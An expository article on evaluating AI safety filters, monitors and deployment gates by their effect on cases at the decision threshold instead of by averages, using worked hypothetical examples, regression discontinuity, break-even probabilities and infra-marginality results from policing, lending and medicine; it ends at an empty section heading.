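# Evaluating AI safety interventions at the decision margin rather than on average

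## How threshold decisions work and why averages can mislead

In many AI safety measures, a classifier, test or human reviewer scores each case, and the developer acts on the cases that score above a threshold. Evaluating such a measure at the decision margin means examining its effect on the cases closest to the threshold, since only their treatment changes when someone tightens or loosens it slightly. Evaluators more often judge a measure by its average effect on all the cases it applies to. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, even about whether the measure does good or harm.

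The reasoning applies to refusals, monitors and deployment gates. In a refusal, a filter or the model itself declines a request that looks dangerous. Monitors read conversations or the actions of AI agents and alert a human reviewer when something looks wrong. Deployment gates are rules that let a developer release a model only if it passes a test or has specified safeguards in place.

### A request filter

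A request filter is the simplest case. Before a chatbot answers, a small classifier reads the user's request and returns a score, s, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for requests that look more harmful. The operator picks a threshold, c. If s is at or above c, the system intervenes by refusing the request or passing it to a less capable model (a fallback). Otherwise, the chatbot answers as normal.

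Such a filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that triggers the intervention. A missed harm is a harmful request that scores below the threshold and is answered. For a fixed classifier, lowering the threshold c reduces missed harms but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a real filter of this kind. The company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including, as a safety margin, some that Anthropic considered very likely benign. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with more detailed exemptions for benign uses, and biology fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic defended the broad launch filter on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic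 and that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. That is a sensible argument for having a filter, but whether the safety margin was the right width depends on what would have happened if Fable 5 had answered the requests inside it.

### Potential outcomes and average effects

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what would have happened under each decision. Every request has two potential outcomes, $Y_1$ if the system blocks it and $Y_0$ if the model answers it. The effect of blocking the request is $Y_1 - Y_0$. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to data from outside experiments.

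A nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller is toxic gets a useful reply if the model answers, and loses a few minutes looking it up if the filter blocks the question. The effect of blocking is therefore a small loss, and it would be smaller still under a fallback, because the weaker model probably knows the answer too. If a would-be poisoner sends the same words, blocking may prevent a serious harm, or it may prevent nothing, because the answer is on the first page of a search engine or the model would have declined by itself. For any single request, the operator sees only one of the two outcomes, so nobody can measure the effect on an individual case directly. People can only estimate a mean over a group of cases, under assumptions.

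Which group matters a great deal. Three means are relevant here:

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0], \qquad E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid s \ge c], \qquad \tau(c) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid s = c]$$

The leftmost quantity is the average effect over all cases, which compares blocking every request with blocking none. The middle one is the average effect over treated cases (the requests the filter blocks), which compares the present filter with no filter. The rightmost, τ(c), is the marginal effect, which is the mean effect for requests at the threshold. Only τ(c) is relevant to whether to raise or lower the threshold slightly.

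All three assume that blocking one request does not affect the outcomes of other requests. That assumption fails when a user rewords a blocked question and tries again.

### A filter that does good on average and blocks too much

The three can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks 20,000 requests a day. Blocking a harmful request gains 100 units, blocking a harmless one loses 1 unit, and the model would answer anything the filter let through.

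| Score | Blocked per day | Share harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Net gain | Gain per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 3,000 | +197,000 | +39.4 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 4,800 | +15,200 | +3.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 9,980 | −7,980 | −0.8 |
| All blocked requests | 20,000 | 11.1% | 2,220 | 17,780 | +204,220 | +10.2 |

In the lowest band, for instance, blocking 20 harmful requests gains 2,000 units and blocking 9,980 harmless ones loses 9,980, for a net loss of 7,980.

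The filter gains about 10.2 units per block on average, but half of its blocks are of requests scoring below 0.7, and these lose an average of 0.8 units each. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let through 20 more harmful requests and 9,980 more harmless ones each day, and would increase the daily total from 204,220 to 212,200 units. An operator who looked only at the average might well extend the filter instead, because large gains from the highest-scoring requests hide the losses near the threshold. Raising the threshold would keep those gains, since requests scoring above 0.9 would still be blocked.

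The average over all cases is misleading in a different direction. Suppose the service receives a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 of the 980,000 scoring below 0.5 is harmful. Blocking those as well would catch 98 more harmful requests, but at a net loss of about 970,000 units. The average effect of blocking every request is then roughly −0.77 units per request. That is a good reason not to shut the service down, but it doesn't show whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the better threshold.

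The table's result for each band is itself an average. Requests scoring 0.69 may be worth blocking while those scoring 0.51 are not, in which case the best threshold is somewhat below 0.7. Narrower bands would resolve this if each contained enough cases.

### A filter that looks poor on average and blocks too little

The average over treated cases is a weighted mean of τ(s) for every score from c upwards. If the effect of blocking rises steadily with the score, this average always overstates τ(c), the effect at the threshold. But the effect need not rise with the score, so operators can't rely on discounting their averages to correct the error.

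The most plausible reason in AI is that the model has its own defences. Bluntly worded harmful requests get the highest scores, but a safety-trained model tends to refuse them unaided, so blocking them usually changes nothing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors catch such requests more often than the ones the model would answer, although standard evaluation counts every catch the same.

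A second invented filter has a threshold of 0.9 and the same gains and losses, except that blocking a harmful request gains 100 units only if the model would have answered it. The model would answer all the harmless requests.

| Score | Requests per day | Harmful | Harmful, and the model would answer | Harmless | Net gain from blocking | Gain per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more (blocked now) | 10,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 7,000 | −1,000 | −0.1 |
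| 0.8 to 0.9 (let through now) | 5,000 | 200 | 100 | 4,800 | +5,200 | +1.04 |

As it stands the filter loses 1,000 units a day. The natural reaction is to raise the threshold or switch the filter off. Switching it off would indeed recover the 1,000 units, but lowering the threshold to 0.8 does better, because it brings in softly worded requests that the model would otherwise have answered, and the total moves from −1,000 to +4,200. (Blocking only the band from 0.8 to 0.9 would be better still, at +5,200. A single threshold cannot do that.)

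A filter can also look poor because people have the wrong idea of what a good one looks like. Suppose again that the model answers every request it receives, and that only 3% of blocked requests are harmful. Ninety-seven of every hundred blocked users then have a legitimate complaint. But if answering a harmful request loses 100 units and blocking a harmless one loses 1, each block still gains about 2 units on average. If 2% of the requests just under the threshold are harmful, blocking those would gain about 1 unit each, so the threshold should be lower. The break-even probability, the chance of harm at which blocking and answering have the same expected loss, is only about 1% here.

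### What precision, recall and refusal rates leave out

Developers usually evaluate a classifier by counting its results on a labelled test set, and rarely report effects in units of gain and loss. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the standard definitions. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A refusal rate is a cruder measure because it is the share of all requests that the system refuses, whether harmful or harmless.

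With a threshold of 0.5, the filter has a precision of 11.1%, a recall of 95.8%, a false positive rate of 1.8% and a refusal rate of 2%. These four figures cannot reveal that blocking the lowest band produces a net loss. If the 2,220 harmful requests among the 20,000 blocks were instead split into 1,000 in the top band, 720 in the middle and 500 in the lowest, all four figures and the total gain of 204,220 would stay the same. But blocking the lowest band would now gain 40,500 units a day, so raising the threshold to 0.7 would be a mistake, whereas it would improve the original filter.

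Economists and statisticians met this problem while studying discrimination, and they call it infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example about police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, although officers apply the same threshold to everyone. Any threshold above 1% and up to 50% would produce the same success rates, so the success rate, also called precision, carries almost no information about where the threshold is.

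Simoiu and colleagues also drew smooth risk curves for two hypothetical groups, since their example with only two types of driver per group may look contrived. Police search 71% of the first group and find contraband in 39% of those searches; for the second group the figures are 64% and 44%. These rates fit search thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, but they fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well. We therefore can't tell from the rates which group faces the lower threshold, and so the harsher treatment.

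*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains the general point using the distribution of risk. Precision is the mean risk of everyone above the threshold. The best threshold depends on the risk of the people right at it, because it sits where the benefits of one more intervention equal its drawbacks. Precision, the false positive rate and the share flagged all mix these people with those further above or below the threshold. The paper is about bail and lending, but the same arithmetic applies to a request filter.

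Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is misleading here. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that it treats both kinds of error as equally costly. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. In the example with a million requests a day, accuracy is 98.2% at a threshold of 0.5, 99.2% at 0.7 and 99.7% at 0.9. It is highest, at 99.8%, with no filter, because harmful requests are so rare. An operator who tuned for accuracy would switch off a filter worth over 200,000 units a day.

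Test sets add another distortion because their mix of cases seldom matches real traffic. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores logged conversations from 0 to 1 in 14 categories of harm, so that reviewers can look at the worst. By default, it flags a conversation when any score reaches 0.5. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, it catches 78.6% of harmful requests. On a test set that is half harmful, those two rates imply a precision of 94%. If the same rates held in traffic where 0.23% of requests are harmful, as in the invented service above, precision would be about 3.5%. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. This corrects the mix, but a 5% limit on false positives is based on how much reviewers can read, so it doesn't show whether the last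 conversation flagged was worth reading.

Refusal rates obscure the decision margin the most. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At that launch, almost every biology question went to the weaker model. Both can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

A fair objection is that precision can be computed at more than one threshold. Multiplying precision by the number of blocks gives the number of harmful requests blocked, and subtracting the totals at 0.7 from those at 0.5 recovers the 20 harmful requests among 10,000. Hardt and Recht show that expected cost is a weighted combination of recall and the false positive rate, so anyone who has both rates at each threshold, along with the costs, can compare the totals. The objection is right about the 0.5 filter, because labelled test data contain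 the information needed to assess it, but summarising the data in one figure discards that information.

It is much less help with the filter whose threshold is 0.9, because the labels record what kind of request came in, not what the model would have done with it or what the user would have done next. An operator who credited 100 units to every blocked request labelled harmful would value the present filter at +293,000 units a day, when it actually loses 1,000. The same calculation for the band from 0.8 to 0.9 gives +15,200, against a true gain of 5,200. The label-based estimate therefore supports lowering the threshold, which is correct here only by luck. If the model would answer 40 of the 200 harmful requests in that band instead of 100, blocking the band would lose 800 units a day, but the label-based estimate would still be +15,200. To find out what blocking changes, an operator needs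 to compare outcomes for requests the filter blocked with outcomes for similar requests it let through, as regression discontinuity does around a threshold.

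## The rule for setting a threshold

An operator who can move a threshold needs to know which direction does more good. Let f(s) be the density of scores, so that a narrow band of width δ around s contains a share of about f(s)δ of all cases. Let λ be the cost of carrying out one intervention, such as a reviewer's time, insofar as the outcome Y leaves it out. If every case scoring c or more gets the intervention, the expected value per case is

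$$V(c) = E[Y_0] + \int_c^{\infty} (\tau(s) - \lambda)\, f(s)\, ds$$

The first term is the mean outcome with no interventions at all. The integral adds the net effect of intervening at each score from c upwards. The threshold appears only as the lower limit of the integral, so the derivative is

$$\frac{dV}{dc} = -f(c)\,(\tau(c) - \lambda)$$

Lowering the threshold by a small δ brings in f(c)δ more cases, and each adds τ(c) − λ on average. Lowering the threshold therefore helps if τ(c) is greater than λ, and raising it helps if τ(c) is less than λ. At the best threshold, τ(c) equals λ, unless the best choice is to treat everyone or no one.

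The density of requests at the threshold affects how much is gained or lost by moving it, but not which direction it should move. In the three-band filter, λ is zero because the outcomes already include the losses of wrongly blocked users. If the 10,000 requests between 0.5 and 0.7 are evenly spread and equally risky, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 releases about 500 of them and gains about 400 units a day. A service with a tenth of the traffic would gain a tenth as much from the same move.

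A threshold where τ(s) = λ can be either a local maximum or a local minimum of V. It is a maximum if τ(s) rises through λ as the score increases. If τ(s) falls through λ, it is a minimum, and moving the threshold in either direction would increase V.

### Ghosh and Wager's lemma

The rule needs an estimate of τ(c). Regression discontinuity supplies one, the jump in mean outcomes at the threshold, written τ_RD. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, show that this jump has a direct interpretation as a guide to policy. Let A be 1 for a case that gets the intervention and 0 for one that does not, and let E[Y] be the mean outcome before subtracting any cost of intervening. Their Lemma 1 is

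$$\tau_{RD} = \frac{\partial E[Y]/\partial c}{\partial E[A]/\partial c}, \qquad \frac{\partial E[A]}{\partial c} = -f(c)$$

The numerator is the change in the mean outcome as the threshold moves, and the denominator is the change in the share of cases treated. Their ratio is the gain per extra case treated. If each treatment costs λ, a planner should lower the threshold if and only if τ_RD exceeds λ.

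Adjusting a threshold affects the cases at the threshold. For anyone deciding whether to adjust it, the lemma therefore largely answers the common complaint that regression discontinuity measures effects only for those cases. One of Ghosh and Wager's examples is a Japanese health check in which patients whose fasting blood sugar reaches 110 mg/dL get a diagnosis of pre-diabetes and follow-up care. The jump in health at 110 helps to show whether the threshold should be moved to 108 or 112, though not whether follow-up care would help someone at 150.

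The lemma has three conditions. First, moving the threshold must leave the distribution of scores and potential outcomes unchanged. Second, the density of scores must be continuous and positive at the threshold, since otherwise there may be no cases there to learn from. Third, mean outcomes with and without the intervention must vary continuously with the score. A filter would violate the third condition if a score of 0.5 triggered both a refusal and a warning on the user's account, because the jump in outcomes at the threshold would combine the effects of both.

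Most of the paper deals with people who face the threshold repeatedly, as patients do at annual check-ups. Treatment one year can change the next year's score, so the simple comparison of two potential outcomes no longer applies. Ghosh and Wager show that the ratio still has its cost-benefit meaning if both outcomes and treatments are totalled over time.

### The break-even probability

For a request filter, the rule takes a simpler form. Let p(s) be the share of requests with score s that are harmful, H the gain from blocking a harmful request, and K the cost of blocking a harmless one. Then

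$$\tau(s) = p(s)H - (1 - p(s))K$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p(s) > \frac{K}{H+K}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With H = 100 and K = 1, it is 1/101, or just under 1%, so the three-band filter should block requests with a 4% chance of being harmful and answer those with a 0.2% chance. If each block also adds a loss of λ, the break-even probability rises to (K + λ)/(H + K).

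H is the gain from blocking a harmful request, which may be much less than the harm the user intends. If the model would refuse four in five harmful requests on its own, H falls from 100 to 20 and the break-even probability rises to 1/21, or 4.8%. Blocking requests that have a 4% chance of being harmful would then lose slightly more than it gained.

Medicine has long used the same rule. In Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, as *The threshold model revisited* describes it, the threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive this threshold as L/(L + P), where P is the profit of treating a sick patient and L is the loss of treating a healthy one. They add that L/P is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

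The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of H to K, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that any reasonable table of costs for two classes and two decisions can be reduced to a single number when choosing between the decisions. Changing only H or K can reverse the decision. If H is 1,000 and K is still 1, the break-even probability is about 0.1%, and blocking the lowest of the three bands gains 10,020 units a day instead of losing 7,980.

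Elkan also warns against measuring costs from shifting baselines. A widely used German credit dataset came with a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But refusing a loan leaves the bank in the same position whichever kind of customer it refused, so both refusals should have the same cost. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, because the difference between lending and refusing is still correct for each kind of customer, and the break-even chance of default is 1/6 either way. It does distort comparisons between different sets of customers. A filter's operator could make a worse mistake by counting a useful answer as a gain of 1 and a refusal as a loss of 1, when the refused user is back where they started. That doubles K, which roughly doubles the break-even probability.

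The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At that threshold the odds of cancer are one to four, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an operator who blocks requests of which 0.2% are harmful is acting as though H were at least 499 times K. People who can't say how many wrongful refusals of nurses would be as bad as helping one poisoner may still be able to say whether 499 is far too high.

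*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, and many classifiers produce scores that only rank cases. An operator therefore shouldn't set c to 1/101 without first checking that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the requests scoring 0.2 are harmful, and so on. In the three-band filter, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 0.2% chance of harm, so the operator has to find the score at which the measured share of harmful requests crosses 1%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that calibration at this one point is enough, even if the scores are wrong elsewhere, provided that cases above the threshold have more than the break-even probability and cases below it have less.

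### The matching slope on the ROC curve

Developers often choose thresholds from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The marginal rule picks out a point on that curve. Let f₁ be the density of scores among harmful requests, f₀ the density among harmless ones, and π the share of all requests that are harmful. Lowering the threshold by δ raises recall by f₁(c)δ and the false positive rate by f₀(c)δ, so the slope of the curve is f₁(c)/f₀(c). Bayes' rule connects the slope to the odds of harm at the threshold:

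$$\frac{p(c)}{1-p(c)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f_1(c)}{f_0(c)}$$

At the best threshold those odds equal K/H. The slope there must therefore be

$$\frac{f_1(c)}{f_0(c)} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{K}{H}$$

which matches the condition that Rousson and Zumbrunn give for medical tests. In the earlier service with a million requests a day, 2,318 are harmful, so the required slope is about 4.3. Between scores of 0.7 and 0.9 the slope averages about 18, and between 0.5 and 0.7 it averages about 0.9, which again puts the threshold near 0.7.

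The slope also corrects for a test set with the wrong mix of cases. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on test data that are half harmful. A request's chance of harm in real traffic reaches 1/101 only when the request is 4.3 times as likely to come from the harmful half of the test data as from the harmless half, which corresponds to a score of 0.81. This assumes that harmful and harmless requests in the test set each resemble their counterparts in traffic.

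A popular alternative is to maximise the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. On a smooth curve, the maximum is where the slope equals 1. Choosing that point sets the break-even probability equal to π, so the rarity of harmful requests determines how much weight the operator gives to their harm. In the example, it implies that H is 430 times K. If harmful requests became ten times rarer, the implied ratio would be ten times higher.

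Rousson and Zumbrunn tested this on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. By the Youden index, the most accurate cutoff for one prediction model was a risk of 0.306. The cutoff worked well for a doctor whose break-even probability was close to 0.306. As that probability moved away from 0.306, the cutoff's net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

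### Precision at the threshold

The quantity p(c) is the precision at the threshold, not the average precision over all blocked requests. If p(c) equals the break-even probability, moving the threshold slightly gains nothing, and the threshold may be at its best position. The filter as a whole gains nothing if its average precision equals the break-even probability.

An operator who confused the two could block far too many requests. The three-band filter gains so much from blocking its highest-scoring requests that it could block another 206,000 a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, before its average precision fell to 1/101. At that point it would block 226,000 requests a day for no net gain, whereas blocking 10,000 gains over 200,000 units.

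Statisticians face the same issue when they test thousands of hypotheses at once and flag the most promising. They usually limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) simulated a standard procedure that keeps this rate at 5% and found that, in some settings, the last result it flagged was false more than 30% of the time. A researcher who would accept one false lead for every nineteen real ones should drop that last result, even though the list as a whole meets the 5% limit.

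They also describe a researcher for whom following up a false lead loses nine times what a true discovery gains, so the researcher breaks even when 10% of leads are false. A list with a 10% false discovery rate would be worth no more to this researcher than an empty one. Anyone content with a list that averages 10% must therefore tolerate a higher rate of false leads at the threshold, perhaps 20% or 30%.

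Soloff and colleagues propose a procedure that controls the error rate of the last flagged result instead of the average. Its accuracy improves slowly with more data, because few cases lie near any given threshold. In one calculation with a target of 20%, the upper end of the 95% range for the error rate at the threshold was 24% with 1,000 hypotheses and 21% with 64,000, so 64 times as much data reduced the excess only fourfold. A filter's operator should expect similar difficulty, since a sample that is large enough to measure average precision well may be too small to measure precision at the threshold.

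### Two groups under one threshold

Average precision is also a poor way to compare how a filter treats different groups of users. Suppose free accounts and business accounts each send 100,000 requests a day, and the filter blocks any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful.

| | Blocked requests that are 2% harmful | Blocked requests that are 40% harmful | All blocked | Average precision |
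|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 21% |
| Business accounts | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

The filter applies the same threshold to business and free accounts. Its precision, shown in the last column, is lower for business accounts because free accounts send more requests that are obviously dangerous. An auditor who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that the filter is too strict with business accounts. Raising the threshold for business accounts would release requests of which 2% are harmful, at a loss of about one unit per request.

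The comparison can even give the wrong answer about which group faces the stricter filter. If the operator lowers the threshold only for free accounts and blocks another 1,000 of their requests, of which 0.5% are harmful, free users now face the stricter filter. Yet average precision for free accounts falls only to 14%, still well above 3.9%.

This is the same infra-marginality problem as in the earlier example of police searches. Economists know it best as a flaw in outcome tests, which Gary Becker proposed. In such a test, if a bank's black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, that suggests the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy black applicants. Gaebler and Goel (2024) show in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* how the test can wrongly indicate discrimination by a lender that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance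 of repaying, because one group of borrowers repays 71% of the time and the other 64%.

Real data show signs of the same problem. Simoiu and colleagues examined 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Searches found contraband on 32% of the white drivers searched and 29% of the black drivers, a small gap. Their model estimates thresholds and distributions of risk together, and it estimated that police searched white drivers when the chance of contraband reached 15% and black drivers when it reached 7%. In Raleigh, searches succeeded more often for black drivers (16%) than for white drivers (13%), so an outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The model estimated a lower threshold for black drivers there too, at 6% compared with 9% for white drivers.

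Goel, who also worked on the North Carolina study, and Gaebler say that those threshold estimates are sensitive to the model's exact form and that the data alone do not determine them. They propose a simpler test that uses decision rates as well as success rates. Applied to a filter, the test would indicate a lower threshold for a group only if the filter blocked that group more often and with lower precision. That result is guaranteed to be correct if one group's share of the requests at each level of risk only rises or only falls as the risk of harm increases. They found that this condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police stops. Across 2.8 million stops in California, their test indicated widespread discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers.

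The test avoids false accusations but can miss real disparities. In the example, after the operator lowers the threshold for free accounts, the filter blocks them more often but with higher precision. The two comparisons then point in opposite directions, so the test detects no disparity.

Another option is to look directly at borderline cases. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review, applies Gaebler and Goel's test only to papers scored closest to the acceptance threshold. The chance of acceptance still varies among these papers, so the sample is only approximately marginal.

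### The argument for looking only at the margin

The case for judging a threshold by its marginal effect rests on four premises:

1. The filter already exists and will stay in place.
2. The decision is where to set its threshold.
3. The change under consideration is small, so it alters the treatment only of cases close to the threshold.
4. Moving the threshold changes nothing else about any case.

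If all four premises hold, moving the threshold affects only the cases near it, and the filter's record on other cases is irrelevant. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether they are true.

The first two fail when someone is deciding whether to have the filter at all, because that decision depends on the filter's total effect, including costs that are the same at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the three-band filter gains 212,200 units a day. If running the classifier on the day's million requests cost 0.25 units each, the total cost of 250,000 units would exceed that gain, and the operator should switch the filter off however well it was tuned.

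Medical researchers make this comparison routinely. Rousson and Zumbrunn compare each prediction model with treating everyone and treating no one. In the Framingham data, a model using only cholesterol beat both alternatives for break-even probabilities from about 0.15 to 0.35, and a model that added sex, age, weight and blood pressure beat them from about 0.15 to 0.5. Outside those ranges, a doctor would do about as well or better by treating everyone or no one.

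The third premise holds only for small moves. The losses just above 0.5 justify raising the three-band filter's threshold, but they don't show how far to raise it. An operator who raised it to 0.9 would lose the 15,200 units a day that the filter gains between 0.7 and 0.9. To evaluate a large move, the operator needs to know the marginal effect at every score between the old threshold and the new one.

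The fourth premise is the first condition of Ghosh and Wager's lemma. It fails if users reword their requests in response to a new threshold, or if reviewers have less time for other alerts because of the extra ones.

### Scores that rank cases badly

An operator can reach the best threshold through a series of small improvements if the benefit of intervening rises steadily with the score. If it doesn't, the operator may get stuck at a worse one. Suppose that blocking requests scoring above 0.8 gains 50,000 units a day. Requests between 0.6 and 0.8 are mostly chemistry homework, and blocking them loses 3,000. Requests between 0.4 and 0.6 include carefully disguised ones that the model tends to answer, and blocking this group gains 8,000. Blocking anything lower causes a large loss.

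A threshold of 0.8 yields 50,000 units, 0.6 yields 47,000 and 0.4 yields 55,000. Both 0.8 and 0.4 are local optima. Any small move from 0.8 makes the result worse, so someone following the marginal rule would stay there, even though 0.4 is better.

The ROC curve can show part of this. Hardt and Recht prove that if a filter ranks requests by how much more likely they are to come from the harmful group than the harmless one, the curve's slope never increases as the threshold falls. Other scores can produce dents in the curve, and the required slope may then occur at several points. But the curve only measures how well the score ranks requests by their chance of being harmful. A score could rank requests perfectly by that chance but badly by the benefit of blocking them, and the curve would not show it.

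Evidence from other fields suggests that such mismatches are common. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials, which tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and smaller school classes. In most of them, the people at highest risk of a bad outcome benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) found that a programme to keep discharged patients from returning to hospital seemed less effective for patients with higher predicted risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses an unemployment insurance programme where a model improved on earlier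 predictions of how long people would claim benefits, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the intervention helped them.

One remedy is to score cases by the estimated effect of intervening. Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate estimates by giving the model partial access to the outcomes in advance, and found that scoring by effect then worked much better than scoring by risk. In most of the trials, the information actually available was too limited to estimate effects that accurately. A risk score may therefore be the best an operator has, in which case it is worth testing a few thresholds well away from the current one.

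### Differences in severity

The break-even formula treats H as constant, but two requests with the same chance of being harmful can differ enormously in how much harm they could do. Elkan gives the example of a bank checking card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment of x dollars gains about $20 in deterrence and saves the x dollars. Refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance and the bank's 2% fee. The break-even probability of fraud is then

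$$\frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

which is 15.5% for a $100 payment and 2.1% for a $10,000 one. A single threshold on the probability of fraud would be too strict with small payments or too lenient with large ones.

Request filters have the same problem on a larger scale. If K is 1, the break-even probability is 9.1% when blocking a harmful request gains 10 units, and 0.01% when it gains 10,000. An operator can deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each category of harm, or by scoring requests on expected harm instead of probability.

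The general rule still holds when cases differ in severity, because τ(c) is a mean over all cases at the threshold. But rare, severe cases make that mean harder to estimate. If one request in a million near the threshold would cause a loss of 10 million units, it adds 10 units to the average benefit of blocking, more than enough to make blocking worthwhile in the lowest of the three bands. An operator who receives 10,000 requests near the threshold each day would see one of these harmful requests about every 100 days.

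### Values that resist a common scale

The rule compares τ(c) with λ, so every gain and loss must be in the same unit. Some concerns can be converted into that unit. For example, Sharma and Wilder repeated their comparison with formulas that give extra weight to the people at greatest risk, and accurate estimates of benefit still usually led to better choices than risk scores did. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that there can be strong moral reasons to prioritize the people at greatest risk, even if others would benefit more. Someone may likewise believe that a company should never help build a biological weapon, however many students its refusals inconvenience, or that every user is owed an answer to an innocent medical question.

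People who reject a common scale for the two kinds of error often set a limit instead, such as a false positive rate of at most 1%, and then catch as much harm as they can within it. Hardt and Recht show that the best rule under such a limit is also the best rule for some relative weighting of the two errors, so the operator has arguably still weighed them against each other. In the example service, a 1% limit places the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, which implies that answering one harmful request is as bad as wrongly blocking 499 harmless ones.

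That reply proves less than it seems to, because if harmful requests became ten times rarer, the same 1% limit would imply a weight of about 5,000 on the harm, even if nobody had changed their mind about how bad the harm is.

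## Which cases are marginal

When one fixed score decides every case, the marginal cases are those with scores close to the threshold. Many safety decisions also depend on chance or on who reviews the case, and people use "marginal" or "borderline" for at least four groups:

- requests that score just above or just below a filter's threshold
- alerts that one reviewer would escalate and another would dismiss
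- prompts that the same model refuses on some attempts and answers on others
- cases that a particular policy change would move into or out of the intervention

These groups overlap only partly. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a request scoring 0.51 every time, so chance plays no part. A chatbot might refuse a prompt on four attempts out of ten even though the filter gives it a score of 0.1. A new rule against chemistry questions could block requests that nobody had thought borderline before. Blocking may do good in one of these groups and harm in another, so an estimate for one doesn't automatically apply to the rest. (Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available elsewhere, is a separate idea.)

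Labour economists have a tool, the marginal treatment effect, that describes all four groups on one scale.

### Job training in Sweden

The idea goes back to a study of a Swedish government training programme. Earlier research had often assumed that training raised everyone's wages by the same proportion. In *The Estimation of Wage Gains and Welfare Gains from Self-Selection Models*, Björklund and Moffitt (1983) let the gain vary from person to person and assumed that people enrol when their gain exceeds their costs. If costs are similar for everyone, the people who gain most enrol first, so a subsidy that attracts more trainees brings in people who gain less.

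A study of a training programme compared wage growth between 1974 and 1981 for 87 trainees and 2,014 other people. A trainee with average characteristics gained about 6.5%, but many of the people on the margin of enrolling had negative wage gains. In the model, this was possible because training had negative costs, meaning that trainees got something from it besides higher wages, perhaps a stipend or a more pleasant job. By these estimates, expanding the programme would have lowered average wage growth, although its existing trainees gained on average.

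The numbers are weak evidence about Swedish training, because the standard error on the 6.5% was about 40 percentage points and the calculation assumed normally distributed gains. The evidence that gains varied was much stronger, since a model without unobserved differences in gains fitted the data far worse.

### Propensity and resistance

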